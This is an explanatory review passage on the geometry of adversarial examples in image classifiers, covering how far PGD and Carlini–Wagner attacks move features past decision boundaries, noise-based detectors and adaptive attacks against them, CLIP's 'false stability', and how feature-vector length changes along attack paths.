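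The progress also doesn't reverse soon after the features cross the boundary. In one example of an untargeted attack, the probability of the true class stayed low as the ray was extended to ten times the original perturbation.

A constant rate along the ray doesn't mean that the attack took a straight route. Durgule compared the pixel gradients at successive PGD steps in adversarially trained networks. In a network trained with a perturbation limit of 0.1, the average cosine between them was 0.758 in the early steps, so the attack kept roughly the same direction. In a network trained with a limit of 0.2, it was only 0.198, and the direction became steadier later. Attacks therefore don't always keep a steady direction, though neither result shows how the gradients behave in a network without adversarial training.

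### How far past the boundary PGD goes

Roth and colleagues made most of their measurements on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10. They attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, about the smallest budget at which almost every attack succeeded. These attacks were better aligned than noise of equal size and also moved the features much farther overall.

On average, the scores of the true class and the final, wrong class were equal 43% of the way along the ray. The remaining 57% of the perturbation pushed the image deeper into the wrong class. If the gap between the scores changes at a constant rate, the wrong class's final lead should be about 1.3 times (0.57/0.43) the true class's initial lead.

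Distances in input space are consistent with this. The average distance to the nearest boundary, measured with DeepFool, was 0.27 for natural images and 0.37 for adversarial ones, about 1.4 times as far. The agreement is only rough, because the nearest boundary need not be the one that the attack crossed. Still, these distances rule out the simple idea that adversarial examples can be recognized because they lie right next to a boundary.

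The crossover point, 43% of the way along the ray, is specific to this attack and perturbation budget. PGD doesn't stop at the boundary, so a larger budget would generally put the crossover earlier on the ray. An attack that finds the smallest perturbation needed to change the classification would put it close to 100%.

### Cross first, then shrink

The best-known attack of that second kind is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017. It minimises the sum of the perturbation's squared length and a penalty that stops falling once the target class leads by a margin the attacker has set.

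Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, plotted the paths of this attack through the internal space of a generative classifier, a network that estimates how likely the image would be under each class and picks the class with the highest likelihood. Their network converts an image into a vector of the same size, represents each class as a round cloud of points around its own mean, and picks the class with the nearest mean. The boundary between two classes is therefore flat, as in an ordinary network's feature space, and the difference between their means takes the place of the weight-difference direction.

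The attack first crossed into the target class and continued until it reached the required margin. It then reduced the perturbation while staying inside that class's region, except for occasional single-iteration steps outside. Mackowiak and colleagues could plot this path without distortion in a ten-class model whose class means all lay in one plane. Projected paths from their model of all 1,000 ImageNet classes looked the same.

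This evidence comes from a few plotted paths in an unusual type of network. But the same two stages should occur in ordinary classifiers, because they follow from the two terms of the attack's objective. Once the target class leads by the required margin, the attack can only improve its objective by shrinking the perturbation. PGD has no term for perturbation size, so the two attacks can start in much the same direction and then diverge after crossing the boundary.

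The second stage doesn't always move the features back towards the boundary, either. In the two classifiers with the strongest emphasis on modelling the images themselves, shrinking the perturbation moved the image into a region where the network was even more confident in the wrong class. Confidence can keep rising after the feature vector passes the target class's mean, because it depends on how much closer the vector is to that mean than to the others, measured in squared distance.

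### Looking around in a thousand directions

If some attacks stop just past the boundary and others go well beyond it, their end points should have different surroundings. He, Li and Song (2018) tested this in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*. They moved outwards from an image in random directions, all at right angles to one another, until the predicted class changed, and recorded the distance and the new class. On CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 of a possible 3,072 directions. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used all 784 dimensions both forwards and backwards, which gives 1,568 directions.

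Low-margin Carlini–Wagner examples were very close to the decision boundary in most directions, and the class on the other side was usually the original one. Natural images were farther from the boundary, and their neighbouring regions belonged to a wider mix of classes, although the difference in class mix was smaller on CIFAR-10.

Because of these surroundings, such examples can be countered with region classification, a simple earlier defence that takes a majority vote of the network's predictions at random points around the image. In tests on 100 images from each dataset, the vote gave the right class for 71% of the low-margin examples on CIFAR-10 and 95% on MNIST. He and colleagues then designed an attack whose examples also withstand small random changes, and the vote was right for only 5% of those on CIFAR-10 and 1% on MNIST.

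Even these sturdier examples had less room around them than natural images. He and colleagues trained a small network to spot adversarial examples from the boundary distances and neighbouring classes. The results for the standard CIFAR-10 network show how much the detector depended on the attack:

| Examples used to train the detector | Natural images wrongly flagged | Low-margin examples missed | Sturdier examples missed |
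|---|---|---|---|
| Low-margin | 5.3% | 3.2% | 56.8% |
| Sturdier | 8.4% | 7.4% | 5.3% |

A detector trained on one kind of adversarial example missed more than half of the other kind. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack lands farther past the boundary, and its examples were harder still to detect. Even a detector trained on them missed 32.9% and wrongly flagged 20.0% of natural images. These CIFAR-10 detectors were trained on only 350 examples, and He and colleagues left open whether a better attack could produce examples with surroundings like those of natural images. Fawzi (2018) instead used the boundary's curvature to recognise images with very small adversarial perturbations and estimate their correct labels.

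### The adversarial cone

Roth and colleagues looked for similar structure around PGD examples. In input space, an adversarial image was about 13 times closer to its own original than to any other image in the dataset. They therefore expected random noise to shift the adversarial image's features back towards the original class more than towards any other.

With small to moderate noise, the probability of the original class rose faster than that of any other competing class. But it never became the highest, so adding noise did not generally restore the right answer. The majority vote had succeeded on low-margin examples, and the results probably differ because PGD had pushed its examples much farther past the boundary.

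To picture the neighbourhood, they plotted the probability of the original class on a plane with one axis along the adversarial perturbation and the other along a random perpendicular direction. They averaged the plot over many random directions. The adversarial example lay inside a cone-shaped region where the original class had a low probability, with higher probabilities on both sides. They called this region the adversarial cone and described the example as statistically "surrounded" by its natural class.

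Adding noise to an adversarial image gives the same result as adding the adversarial perturbation to a noisy natural image. The attacker fitted that perturbation to the natural image without noise, so it works less well on the noisy version, which helps to explain the cone.

However, "surrounded" may overstate what an average shows. Averaging many irregular shapes can produce a smooth cone, and a class can become more probable in every direction without becoming the predicted class in any of them. *Persistent Classification* (2024) measures the largest amount of random noise at which an image still keeps its predicted class at least 70% of the time. Adversarial examples usually tolerated much less noise than natural images, which supports the idea that they lie in narrow or sharply curved regions. But the class that noise most often produced was frequently a third class, neither the original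 nor the adversarial one, that the network tends to predict for noisy images.

A small change can often return an adversarial example to its original class even when random noise does not, because the way back, like the attack itself, lies in particular directions. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, used a second loss that needs no class labels. This loss is low when differently cropped and recoloured copies of one image have similar features and other images have different features. Attacks on the classifier also raised this loss, although the attacker had not targeted it. A small pixel change chosen to lower the loss reversed many attacks, while randomly chosen changes were ineffective.

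### A detector built on noise

Adding noise to an adversarial example may not restore the right class, but Roth and colleagues found that it moves the example's features farther along the weight-difference direction than it moves those of a natural image. They used this difference to build a statistical test that needs only the logits.

Take an image that the network assigns to class y. For every other class z, the test measures how much noise η changes the gap between the two logits:

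g = [z_z(x + η) − z_y(x + η)] − [z_z(x) − z_y(x)]

The test averages g over many noise samples. Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so it then subtracts the mean of g for natural images with that pair of classes and divides by the standard deviation of g for those images. If the result exceeds a threshold for any class z, the test flags the image as adversarial. The class that exceeds its threshold by the most is the best guess at the true class.

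For example, suppose an attack has moved an image of class 1 to the features (1, 3) in the two-class network, so that class 2 leads by 2. Noise shifts the features to (1.6, 2.4) on average, which reduces the lead to 0.8, so g is 1.2. A natural image of class 2 might start at the same point and move only to (1.1, 2.9), so its g is 0.2. If g is typically 0.2 for natural images, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the attacked image scores 3.3 and the natural one scores 0. The two images had identical features before the noise, so they could not have been distinguished by the network's original output.

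The test detected between 99.6% and 99.9% of adversarial examples made with ordinary PGD (ε = 2/255) on five ImageNet networks, and wrongly flagged between 0.3% and 1.9% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew about the test and optimised the perturbation to survive the noise. There they allowed a false alarm rate of up to about 5%, instead of 1%.

| CIFAR-10 network | False alarms | Ordinary PGD detected | False alarms, informed attacker | Informed attacker detected |
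|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% | 4.5% | 71.4% |
| Seven-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% | 2.8% | 75.5% |
| Four-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% | 4.1% | 81.3% |

An additional classifier, trained on the test's scores, then predicted the original classes. It raised the wide ResNet's accuracy under ordinary PGD from 2.6% to 92.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Against the informed attacker, accuracy reached 56.0%. The method takes more computing time because every image needs hundreds of extra passes through the network.

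Later work contradicted the figures for the informed attacker. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, including this one, and defeated all of them. They used the released code for the noise test on CIFAR-10 with the same budget of 8/255. Their strongest attack fooled the classifier every time, and the test detected none of the examples, although it would have flagged some clean images by mistake. Another group had independently reported a very similar attack in 2019.

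Tramèr and colleagues attributed the test's early success to the unusual examples that standard attacks produce. PGD examples have abnormally high confidence, while Carlini–Wagner examples lie abnormally close to the boundary. An attacker can deliberately avoid both. Examples from common attacks therefore do tend to lie in a cone, but an adversarial example doesn't have to. Every successful attack still has to move the features along the weight-difference direction. Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the test would work on an adversarially trained network, where they expected their attack to be less effective.

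### False stability in newer models

Research on noise has since moved to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's feature vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the phrase whose vector makes the smallest angle with it. The phrase vectors act as the class weight vectors, so the weight-difference direction still exists, but CLIP scales all vectors to the same length before comparing them.

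In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) measured how far random noise moves CLIP's features, as a fraction of their original length. With noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 per pixel, the features of PGD examples moved less than those of clean images. The order reversed with stronger noise. They called the smaller movement under weak noise "false stability" and suggested that the attack traps the image in a region where small changes have little effect.

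This does not necessarily contradict the older view that adversarial examples are fragile, because the studies measured different things. Xing and colleagues recorded how far the features move in any direction, while the 2019 test recorded movement towards particular classes. Features can move a shorter distance overall and still move further towards the original class. The finding does qualify the rule that adversarial examples react more strongly to noise, because in CLIP, whether they do depends on how strong the noise is.

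Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, found the reversal across eight image datasets, and also with Gaussian noise, changes of colour and geometry, and attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. As the noise increased, the attacked features became more similar to clean ones, until they were about as similar to them as the features of clean images with the same noise. Strong noise therefore moves attacked features towards the features of noisy clean images, which are not exactly where the attacked features were before the attack.

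In CLIP, strong noise could restore many correct answers. Noise of 4/255, the same limit as the attack, gave no effective protection. At 48/255, accuracy on attacked images rose sharply while accuracy on clean images fell more gradually, and the average of the two was 63.0%. When Malik and colleagues applied the noise only to images whose features moved unusually far, the average rose to 66.6%. Roth and colleagues saw a weaker effect in 2019, when noise raised the probability of the original class without making it the most probable. The two studies used different models, attacks and noise levels, so it is unclear which of these explains the difference.

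Adversarial examples against ordinary image classifiers still show the fragility found in earlier work. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) reports that a ResNet-18's confidence on adversarial examples dropped considerably when parts of the images were covered. Malik and colleagues found that strong noise separated attacked images from clean ones much less well in adversarially trained versions of CLIP than in the original model.

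## Does the feature vector get shorter or longer on the way?

On a straight path along the weight-difference direction, the feature vector shortens until it reaches the boundary and then lengthens. This follows from geometry if the last layer has no biases. It is much less certain that real attacks behave this way, because nobody seems to have published the feature norm at each step of an ordinary attack. Durgule, for instance, used recorded trajectories to follow the loss, gradients and predictions. Roth and colleagues measured how far the features travel, which doesn't determine the vector's final length. The evidence that the vector shortens and then lengthens in real attacks is therefore indirect, and comes from calculations and measurements of related quantities.

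### The dip on a straight path

The calculation assumes a last layer without biases, so the boundary between two classes passes through the origin. Split the feature vector φ into a part at right angles to the boundary, with length D, and a part r that lies within the boundary. D is the distance to the boundary, and by Pythagoras

‖φ‖² = D² + ‖r‖²

An attack that moves the feature vector straight toward the boundary reduces D without changing r. The norm therefore falls until the vector reaches the boundary, where D is zero, and rises again on the other side. This is why, in the two-class example, the norm falls from 3.16 at (3, 1) to 2.83 at (2, 2), then returns to 3.16 at (1, 3).

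The fraction of its original length that φ keeps at the boundary equals the cosine of its starting angle from the boundary. At (3, 1) that angle is 26.6°, so the fraction is 0.89. The vector would have to start 60° from the boundary to lose half its length.

Under neural collapse, the classes are farther apart than in that example. Suppose the centred class means form a perfect simplex and each has length 1. With ten classes, the cosine between two means is −1/9, so the squared length of their midpoint is (1 + 1 − 2/9)/4 = 4/9, and its length is 2/3. For C classes, the midpoint's length is √[(C − 2) / (2(C − 1))].

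| Number of classes | Angle between centred means | Length of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0 |
| 3 | 120° | 0.50 |
| 10 | 96° | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 90° | 0.71 |

A feature vector that travels from one class mean to another loses about 30% of its centred length on the way, and the number of classes hardly changes this figure once there are more than a few. The loss would be smaller between similar classes. For example, if two classes have equally long weight vectors only 60° apart, and an image's features point along its own class's weight vector, the feature vector at the boundary is 0.87 times as long as it was at the start.

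Comparing the norms only before and after an attack would miss the dip in between. On average, the PGD attacks of Roth and colleagues crossed the boundary 43% of the way along the ray. A straight path from (3, 1) that crosses the boundary at the same fraction of its length ends near (0.67, 3.33), where the norm is 3.39. The vector is then slightly longer than it was at the start, although it was 11% shorter at the boundary.

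### What the loss gradient does to the length

Real attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which in feature space is p₁w₁ + … + p_C w_C − w_y for an image of class y. Only its component along φ can change the norm to first order, and the inner product of the two is

φ · ∇L = (p₁z₁ + … + p_C z_C) − z_y

A small step of size η along the gradient changes the feature vector's squared length, ‖φ‖², by about 2η(z̄ − z_y), where z̄ is the probability-weighted average of all the logits and z_y is the logit of the true class.

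Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, derived the formula for language models to study what happens without the final normalisation layer, which rescales the last feature vector to a standard length. Training moves against the gradient to lower the loss, and they proved that a small step in that direction lengthens the vector whenever the correct class has the highest logit. Consistent with this, the logits grew rapidly in small language models trained without this normalisation layer or a substitute for it.

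An untargeted attack raises the loss, so the sign reverses. While the true class leads, its logit is above the average and each step shortens the vector. Once a wrong class holds most of the probability, the average is above the true class's logit and each step lengthens the vector. This prediction extends the formula from Kanavalau and colleagues to attacks, which they didn't study.

For a targeted attack on class y′, the relevant quantity is the logit of y′ minus the average logit. In the two-class example, the two attacks compare as follows, with negative values for a step that shortens the vector:

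| Features | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | −0.24 | −1.76 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | +1.76 | +0.24 |

The gradient of the untargeted attack is weak at first, because a confident network has a loss near zero, and becomes strong later. The gradient of the targeted attack starts strong and weakens. PGD takes pixel steps of a fixed size regardless of the gradient's size, so the sign of these numbers matters more than their magnitude.

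With more than two classes, the feature vector's norm should reach its minimum slightly after the boundary in an untargeted attack and slightly before it in a targeted one. Suppose there are three classes, with weight vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and an attack has brought an image of class 1 to the boundary at (2, 2, 0). The third class still has a probability of 0.06, which lowers the probability-weighted average logit to 1.87. The inner product of an untargeted step with the feature vector is 1.87 − 2 = −0.13, so the step is still shortening the vector. For a targeted step towards class 2 it is +0.13, so the step is already lengthening the vector.

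### How a real path can miss the dip

A bias moves the boundary but not the point where a straight path comes closest to the origin. If class 2 has a bias of 1.5, the path from (3, 1) crosses the boundary at (2.75, 1.25), where the norm is 3.02, and the norm reaches its minimum of 2.83 further along the path. If class 1 has a bias of 3 instead, the path crosses at (0.5, 3.5), where the norm is 3.54, which is longer than the 3.16 at the start. Such extreme cases are probably uncommon, because biases in trained networks tend to be small.

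The figure of two thirds for ten classes applies to centred features, but ReLU features usually have a global mean well away from zero. If the global mean is as long as the centred class means and at right angles to them, then a class mean measured from the origin has length √2 ≈ 1.41, and the midpoint between two class means has length √(1 + 4/9) ≈ 1.20. The midpoint is then 15% shorter than a class mean, instead of 33% shorter.

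The same gradient rule can shorten or lengthen the feature vector, depending on the feature map. In the earlier network with two pixels, the path from (3, 1) reached the boundary at (1.4, 1.4) or (2.6, 2.6), depending on which feature was more sensitive. The vector's norm at those points is 0.63 and 1.16 times its starting value, respectively.

In hundreds of dimensions, there is also much more room for sideways movement. Let v be the part of the move that lies within the boundary, and suppose it is at right angles to r. At the crossing,

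‖φ(x′)‖² = ‖φ(x)‖² − D² + ‖v‖²

The feature vector is shorter than at the start only if the features have moved less sideways than towards the boundary. This means the alignment at the crossing must exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71.

That threshold is demanding. With an alignment of 0.3, an image that starts with a norm of 3.16, at distance 1.41 from the boundary, would reach the boundary with a norm of 5.31. But sideways movement can point partly back towards the origin, and then the vector can shorten even with a low alignment. Good alignment with the weight-difference direction doesn't establish that the norm dips unless that component is also measured.

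Many transformers rescale the last feature vector before computing logits, and CLIP divides every vector by its length. Changing the vector's length before this normalisation therefore doesn't affect the loss, and Kanavalau and colleagues proved that in the idealised case the gradient has no component along the vector. A step directly along such a gradient is at right angles to the vector, so it lengthens the vector only slightly, by 0.5% if the step is a tenth as long as the vector. After normalisation the length is essentially fixed, so an attack can only change the vector's direction.

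### Attacks that leave the length alone

If changes in length are a by-product of the gradient, an attack should work better without them. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, tested this. They wrote the gap between the true class and the final wrong class as

(w_y − wⱼ) · φ = ‖w_y − wⱼ‖ · ‖φ‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between φ and the difference of the two weight vectors. An attack that lowers the gap can reduce ‖φ‖ or reduce cos θ, and the gradient contains a term for each. Without biases, only the cosine can change the sign of the gap, so any part of the perturbation that goes into changing the length doesn't help to change the answer.

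Pang and colleagues attacked a wide ResNet with standard training, first with the usual gradient and then with one computed from features scaled to length 1. They left the network itself unchanged. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

| PGD steps | Accuracy, usual gradient | Accuracy, length removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.1% | 62.9% |
| 2 | 50.4% | 33.8% |

After two steps, the attack with the length removed had lowered the network's accuracy by almost 17 percentage points more than the ordinary attack. This is the best evidence that ordinary attacks use part of their perturbation budget to change the feature vector's length, at least in the first steps. According to the formula, the length term shortens the vector while the true class leads. But part of the gain may arise because scaling the features down also evens out the probabilities, which changes how much each wrong class contributes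 to the gradient. Pang and colleagues reported accuracies but not norms, so the size of any shortening is unknown.

An attack can also succeed when it is designed to preserve the feature vector's length. In *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2021), a neural network turns an image into a perturbation in one pass. One term in its training objective turns the attacked features away from the clean ones, ideally to the opposite direction, and another penalises the squared change in norm. The attack reduced a ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.4% to 8.2%, and a MobileNetv2's from 97.0% to 4.1%.

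So an attack can succeed without making the final feature vector shorter. The penalty discourages a change in length but doesn't forbid it, and it applies only to the finished adversarial example. As one of these perturbations is scaled up from zero, the feature vector could still get shorter partway. For example, (3, 1) and (1, 3) have equal norms, but the straight line between them passes through (2, 2), which has a smaller norm.

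### Features near the centre

The oldest measurements relevant to length come from work on detecting adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016) used PCA to compare the features of normal and adversarial images. The adversarial features were mostly near the centre of the distribution, while the normal ones were more spread out. Along the first 500 to 700 principal components, the adversarial features had clearly smaller standard deviations and less extreme values. Along the last 1,000 to 1,500, the pattern reversed, and some adversarial examples lay 5 or 10 standard deviations from the mean.

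A squared centred norm is the sum of the squared projections onto all the components. The first components have by far the largest variance, so the shrinkage along them probably outweighs the growth along the last ones, even though the growth is more striking when measured in standard deviations. The centred vectors were therefore probably shorter on average. Normal images averaged one class with a logit above 20 and adversarial images averaged 0.01, which is consistent with shorter vectors. But a low logit can also come from a vector that points between classes, and both happen near a boundary.

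These were finished adversarial examples, though. An attack that stops just past the boundary leaves them in the dip in feature-vector length, if there is one, while a longer PGD run may move them beyond it.

The vector doesn't shrink evenly. *CIFS* (2021), a study of individual channels, compared the penultimate layer's activations on clean and adversarial images. In a ResNet-18 with standard training, clean images strongly activated the channels that support the prediction, whereas adversarial images tended to amplify channels that count against it. Even shrinking would lower all channels together. The finding is still compatible with a dip in length, because a vector can get shorter as it turns, even though some channels rise, as when (3, 1) becomes (2, 2). Whether the total length rises or falls depends on the balance between the channels that rise and those that fall.

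### A shrinking spread

A more recent study looked at how much images differ from one another. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, worked with feature maps, the grids of activations that each channel produces before the network averages them. For every image and channel they took the mean and the standard deviation over the grid. They state three results, each holding with high probability after an attack:

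- The means vary less from image to image.
- The variance within a grid is smaller on average.
- That variance itself differs less from image to image.

They checked this on CIFAR-10 with a Carlini–Wagner attack and with 100 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. The distributions of means and standard deviations narrowed under both attacks.

The first result is closely related to length. In a typical ResNet, the penultimate feature vector consists of the channel means, and the average squared distance of these vectors from their centre is the sum of the channels' variances. If every channel's mean varies less, this average must shrink. The vectors' lengths measured from the origin may not shrink, because the centre can move outwards at the same time.

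However, Wang and colleagues plotted statistics averaged over 512 channels, and averaging can hide changes in the vector's length. The feature vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) both average 2, so their averages have no spread, although each vector is 1.41 from the centre. The distribution of averages can therefore narrow without the vectors getting shorter, or widen without them getting longer.

We can infer even less about the penultimate vector from the second result. Suppose one channel has a grid of four activations, 0, 0, 0 and 8, and an attack changes them to 2, 2, 2 and 2. The variance within the grid falls from 12 to 0, and the grid's length as a vector halves from 8 to 4. But the last layer receives only the mean, which stays at 2.

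The result may also not carry over to networks with standard training, because the network tested was adversarially trained. In such a network, an attack with a budget of 8/255 moves many images only slightly past the boundary, or not across it at all, and the idealised calculation predicts the shortest vectors near the boundary. In a network with standard training, the same budget can push features far into the wrong class, where the spread might recover.

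Wang and colleagues also built a defence that widens the spread again by adding random noise to each channel's mean and standard deviation. Under PGD, a ResNet-18 trained without adversarial examples had 69.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the defence and 5.3% without it. This doesn't show that the shrinking spread caused the errors, because the defence was also active during training, and random noise inside a network can weaken a gradient attack simply by making the gradient unreliable.

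### Length along a growing perturbation

Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, came closer to measuring a path. They trained an autoencoder at each of several layers of a classifier, using activations from clean inputs. An autoencoder compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from that code. They then increased an adversarial perturbation steadily from zero to twice its usual size and plotted the reconstruction error and the length of the code vector.

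Wójcik and colleagues found that the reconstruction error changed more than the code's length did, most clearly in two of the layers they examined, and was more useful for detecting attacks. They interpret the error as distance from the manifold of normal data, the region that clean activations occupy, and the length as a measure of movement within that region.

This may not carry over to the feature vector itself. Training pushes the codes of clean images towards a Gaussian distribution, so a code can become longer while the activations it represents become shorter. If it does carry over, a change in length is a minor part of what an attack does. The study draws no general conclusion about whether the code gets longer or shorter, so it neither supports nor rules out a dip.

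### The shell that batch normalisation produces

Batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, gives the feature vector a reference length, so a dip would be noticeable. It subtracts each unit's mean over the training images and divides by the standard deviation. Before any learned rescaling, each of the layer's d units then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average squared norm of the layer's output is d. If the units are also close to independent, the output for nearly every image has a norm close to √d and so lies near the surface of a sphere of that radius.

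With 512 independent standard Gaussian units, the typical norm would be 22.6 with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so most feature vectors would lie close to a sphere of radius 22.6. A straight line between two points on this sphere passes through its interior. If the points are 90° apart as seen from the centre, the midpoint has a norm of 16.0, more than nine standard deviations below the typical value.

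Ghose, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Batchnorm Allows Unsupervised Radial Attacks*, measured how closely real networks match this picture. They compared the spread of squared norms with the spread that independent Gaussian units would give, using a ratio where 1 is a perfect match.

| Networks (ResNet-18, 34 and 50) | A quarter of the way through | Three quarters of the way through |
|---|---|---|
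| With batch normalisation | 2.2 to 2.4 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Without it | 4.3 to 5.2 | 2.8 to 4.1 |

The shell is thicker than the ideal, but it is thinner in deeper layers and in networks with batch normalisation. A straight path between classes would still leave the shell by a wide margin.

An attacked image does not have to stay on the shell. After training, batch normalisation uses fixed means and standard deviations rather than adapting to each image, so it can output a vector of any length. Ghose and colleagues' own attack takes advantage of this. Without using any class labels, it first reduces the norm over several steps and then turns the vector away from its original direction. It reduces the norm first because the angle to the original vector starts at zero, where it has no useful gradient, so the attack must begin by changing the vector in some other way.

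Even this attack can't shrink the vector in a straight line. Ghose and colleagues give two reasons. There may be no image whose features lie on the line between the original vector and the origin, and the sign rule used in L∞ attacks distorts the direction. To illustrate the distortion, suppose the features are two pixel values, (3, 1), and the attacker wants to shrink them. The sign rule lowers both by the same amount, say to (2.5, 0.5), which shortens the vector but also turns it from 18° to 11° from the first axis.

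If the network maps few allowed images to the interior of the sphere, an ordinary attack may have to follow the surface. For two points 90° apart, that path is only 11% longer than the straight line, and the norm never dips. Batch normalisation therefore makes a dip easier to recognise without making it more likely. The shell describes the layer's direct output, but the penultimate feature vector usually comes after a learned rescaling, a ReLU and an average over the grid, any of which can change how much the lengths vary.

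### Longer vectors in CLIP

Random noise seems to have the opposite effect in CLIP. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, cite earlier work in which CLIP's image vectors grew gradually longer as noise increased. That work used ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur.

If noise moves the features in a roughly random direction, the vector should get longer. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random move is nearly at right angles to the original vector, so a move half as long as the vector makes it about 12% longer. Whether this explains the growth in CLIP is an open question. A move shortens the vector only if it points closely enough towards the origin. To shorten it, a move as long as the vector itself must point within 60° of the direction straight back to the origin.

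What a longer vector means also depends on which norm a study reports. Researchers often "whiten" CLIP's vectors by subtracting the mean and rescaling so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) compared the raw and whitened norms with conformity, the average cosine similarity between one vector and the rest of a collection, which is high for typical images. Conformity correlated at +0.86 with the raw norm and −0.66 with the whitened norm. Images with longer raw vectors therefore tend to be more typical, but whitening reverses this relationship. Krakover and colleagues refer only to "norms" when they describe the growth under noise, so it is unclear what that growth means.

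Whitened CLIP vectors also form a shell, but a thick one. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) found it 8 to 9 times thicker than the shell that 512 independent Gaussian values would produce. The vectors of clean images vary considerably in length, so a moderate change in length would be weak evidence that any single image had been attacked.

In Krakover and colleagues' experiments with adversarial images, the centre of the attacked images' CLIP vectors moved steadily away from the centre of the clean ones as the perturbation budget grew. But the attacks targeted four other classifiers, not CLIP. For CLIP, these perturbations are closer to structured noise than to an attack, because they weren't chosen to move its features across a boundary. Because CLIP normalises its feature vectors, changing their norm in either direction would not, to first order, help an attack on CLIP itself.

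## What do the low-norm regions of feature space represent?

If an attack shortens the feature vector while moving it toward the boundary, the usual interpretation is that the attacked image now contains little of what the network learned to detect. A region of feature space is low-semantic if its vectors carry little evidence for any learned class, because they are short, have a low cosine with every class mean, or both. Most of what researchers know about such regions comes from out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from the training data, and adversarial examples may behave differently.

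### Strength and familiarity

Pearce and colleagues explain short feature vectors by describing a deep network as a filter. A convolutional unit compares a patch of its input with a pattern of weights and responds most strongly when the two match. Training makes the patterns in the later layers match features that distinguish the training classes. An out-of-distribution image probably contains few of these features, so it activates the last layers weakly and its feature vector is short. The learned features it contains rarely occur in the usual combinations, so its vector also tends to point away from the weight vectors.

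In this account, the feature norm measures the strength of the learned features in an image. The largest cosine between the feature vector and any weight vector measures how familiar their combination is. Pearce and colleagues combine the two in a formula for the network's confidence:

p = 1 / (1 + (C − 1) · exp[−‖φ‖ · (1/(C − 1) + cos θ)])

Here C is the number of classes and θ is the angle between φ and the nearest weight vector. The formula assumes that there are no biases and that the weight vectors have length 1 and form a regular simplex. It also assumes that φ has a cosine of −1/(C − 1) with all the other weight vectors, which is exact only when φ points straight along the nearest one. For ten classes, it gives these rough values:

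| Feature norm | Largest cosine | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | over 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.22 |

Weak features in a familiar combination give about the same confidence as strong features in an unfamiliar one, so low confidence alone isn't enough to tell whether a feature vector is short or points in an unusual direction.

Pearce and colleagues tested the filter idea by training a network on handwritten digits, shrunk to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, and feeding it more than 100 million random pixel patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently were noisy but contained shapes resembling the predicted digits. They also trained ResNet18 networks on each of five image datasets and tested each network on the other four. Both the norm and the largest cosine tended to be lower for images from datasets the network hadn't been trained on.

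The separation was far from perfect. AUROC, a standard score for such detectors, is the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. A detector based on the softmax probabilities averaged 88.4%, and one based on how common each feature vector was in training averaged 92.6%. Pearce and colleagues attribute the 7.4 points missing from a perfect score to overlap, where the network maps familiar and unfamiliar images to the same place. For example, a network trained on clothing images confused digits with ankle boots. Such overlap limits what we can infer from an image's position in feature space.

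### Falling back on a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that a network's predictions often drift towards the class frequencies in the training data as inputs move away from the training distribution. With ten equally common classes, that is 10% for each. If a network had to make the same prediction for every input, these frequencies would give the lowest average cross-entropy.

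They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, with three different losses. To measure how unusual a set of test inputs was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The classifier scored 0.5 if it could not tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separated them perfectly. As this score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the constant guess. The trend held for convolutional networks and transformers.

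Kang and colleagues traced the drift to short feature vectors in the later layers. They rotated digits and added noise to CIFAR-10 images, and found that the later layers passed on a smaller signal as the changes grew stronger. Each layer's weight matrix responds strongly to only a few directions, and the features of training images lie mostly along those directions. Unfamiliar inputs therefore lose more of their signal, and the losses add up over several layers. Suppose a layer responds only to the first of two activations. It passes on a signal of 4 from a familiar input with activations (4, 1), but only 1 from an unfamiliar input with activations (1, 4), although both vectors have the same length.

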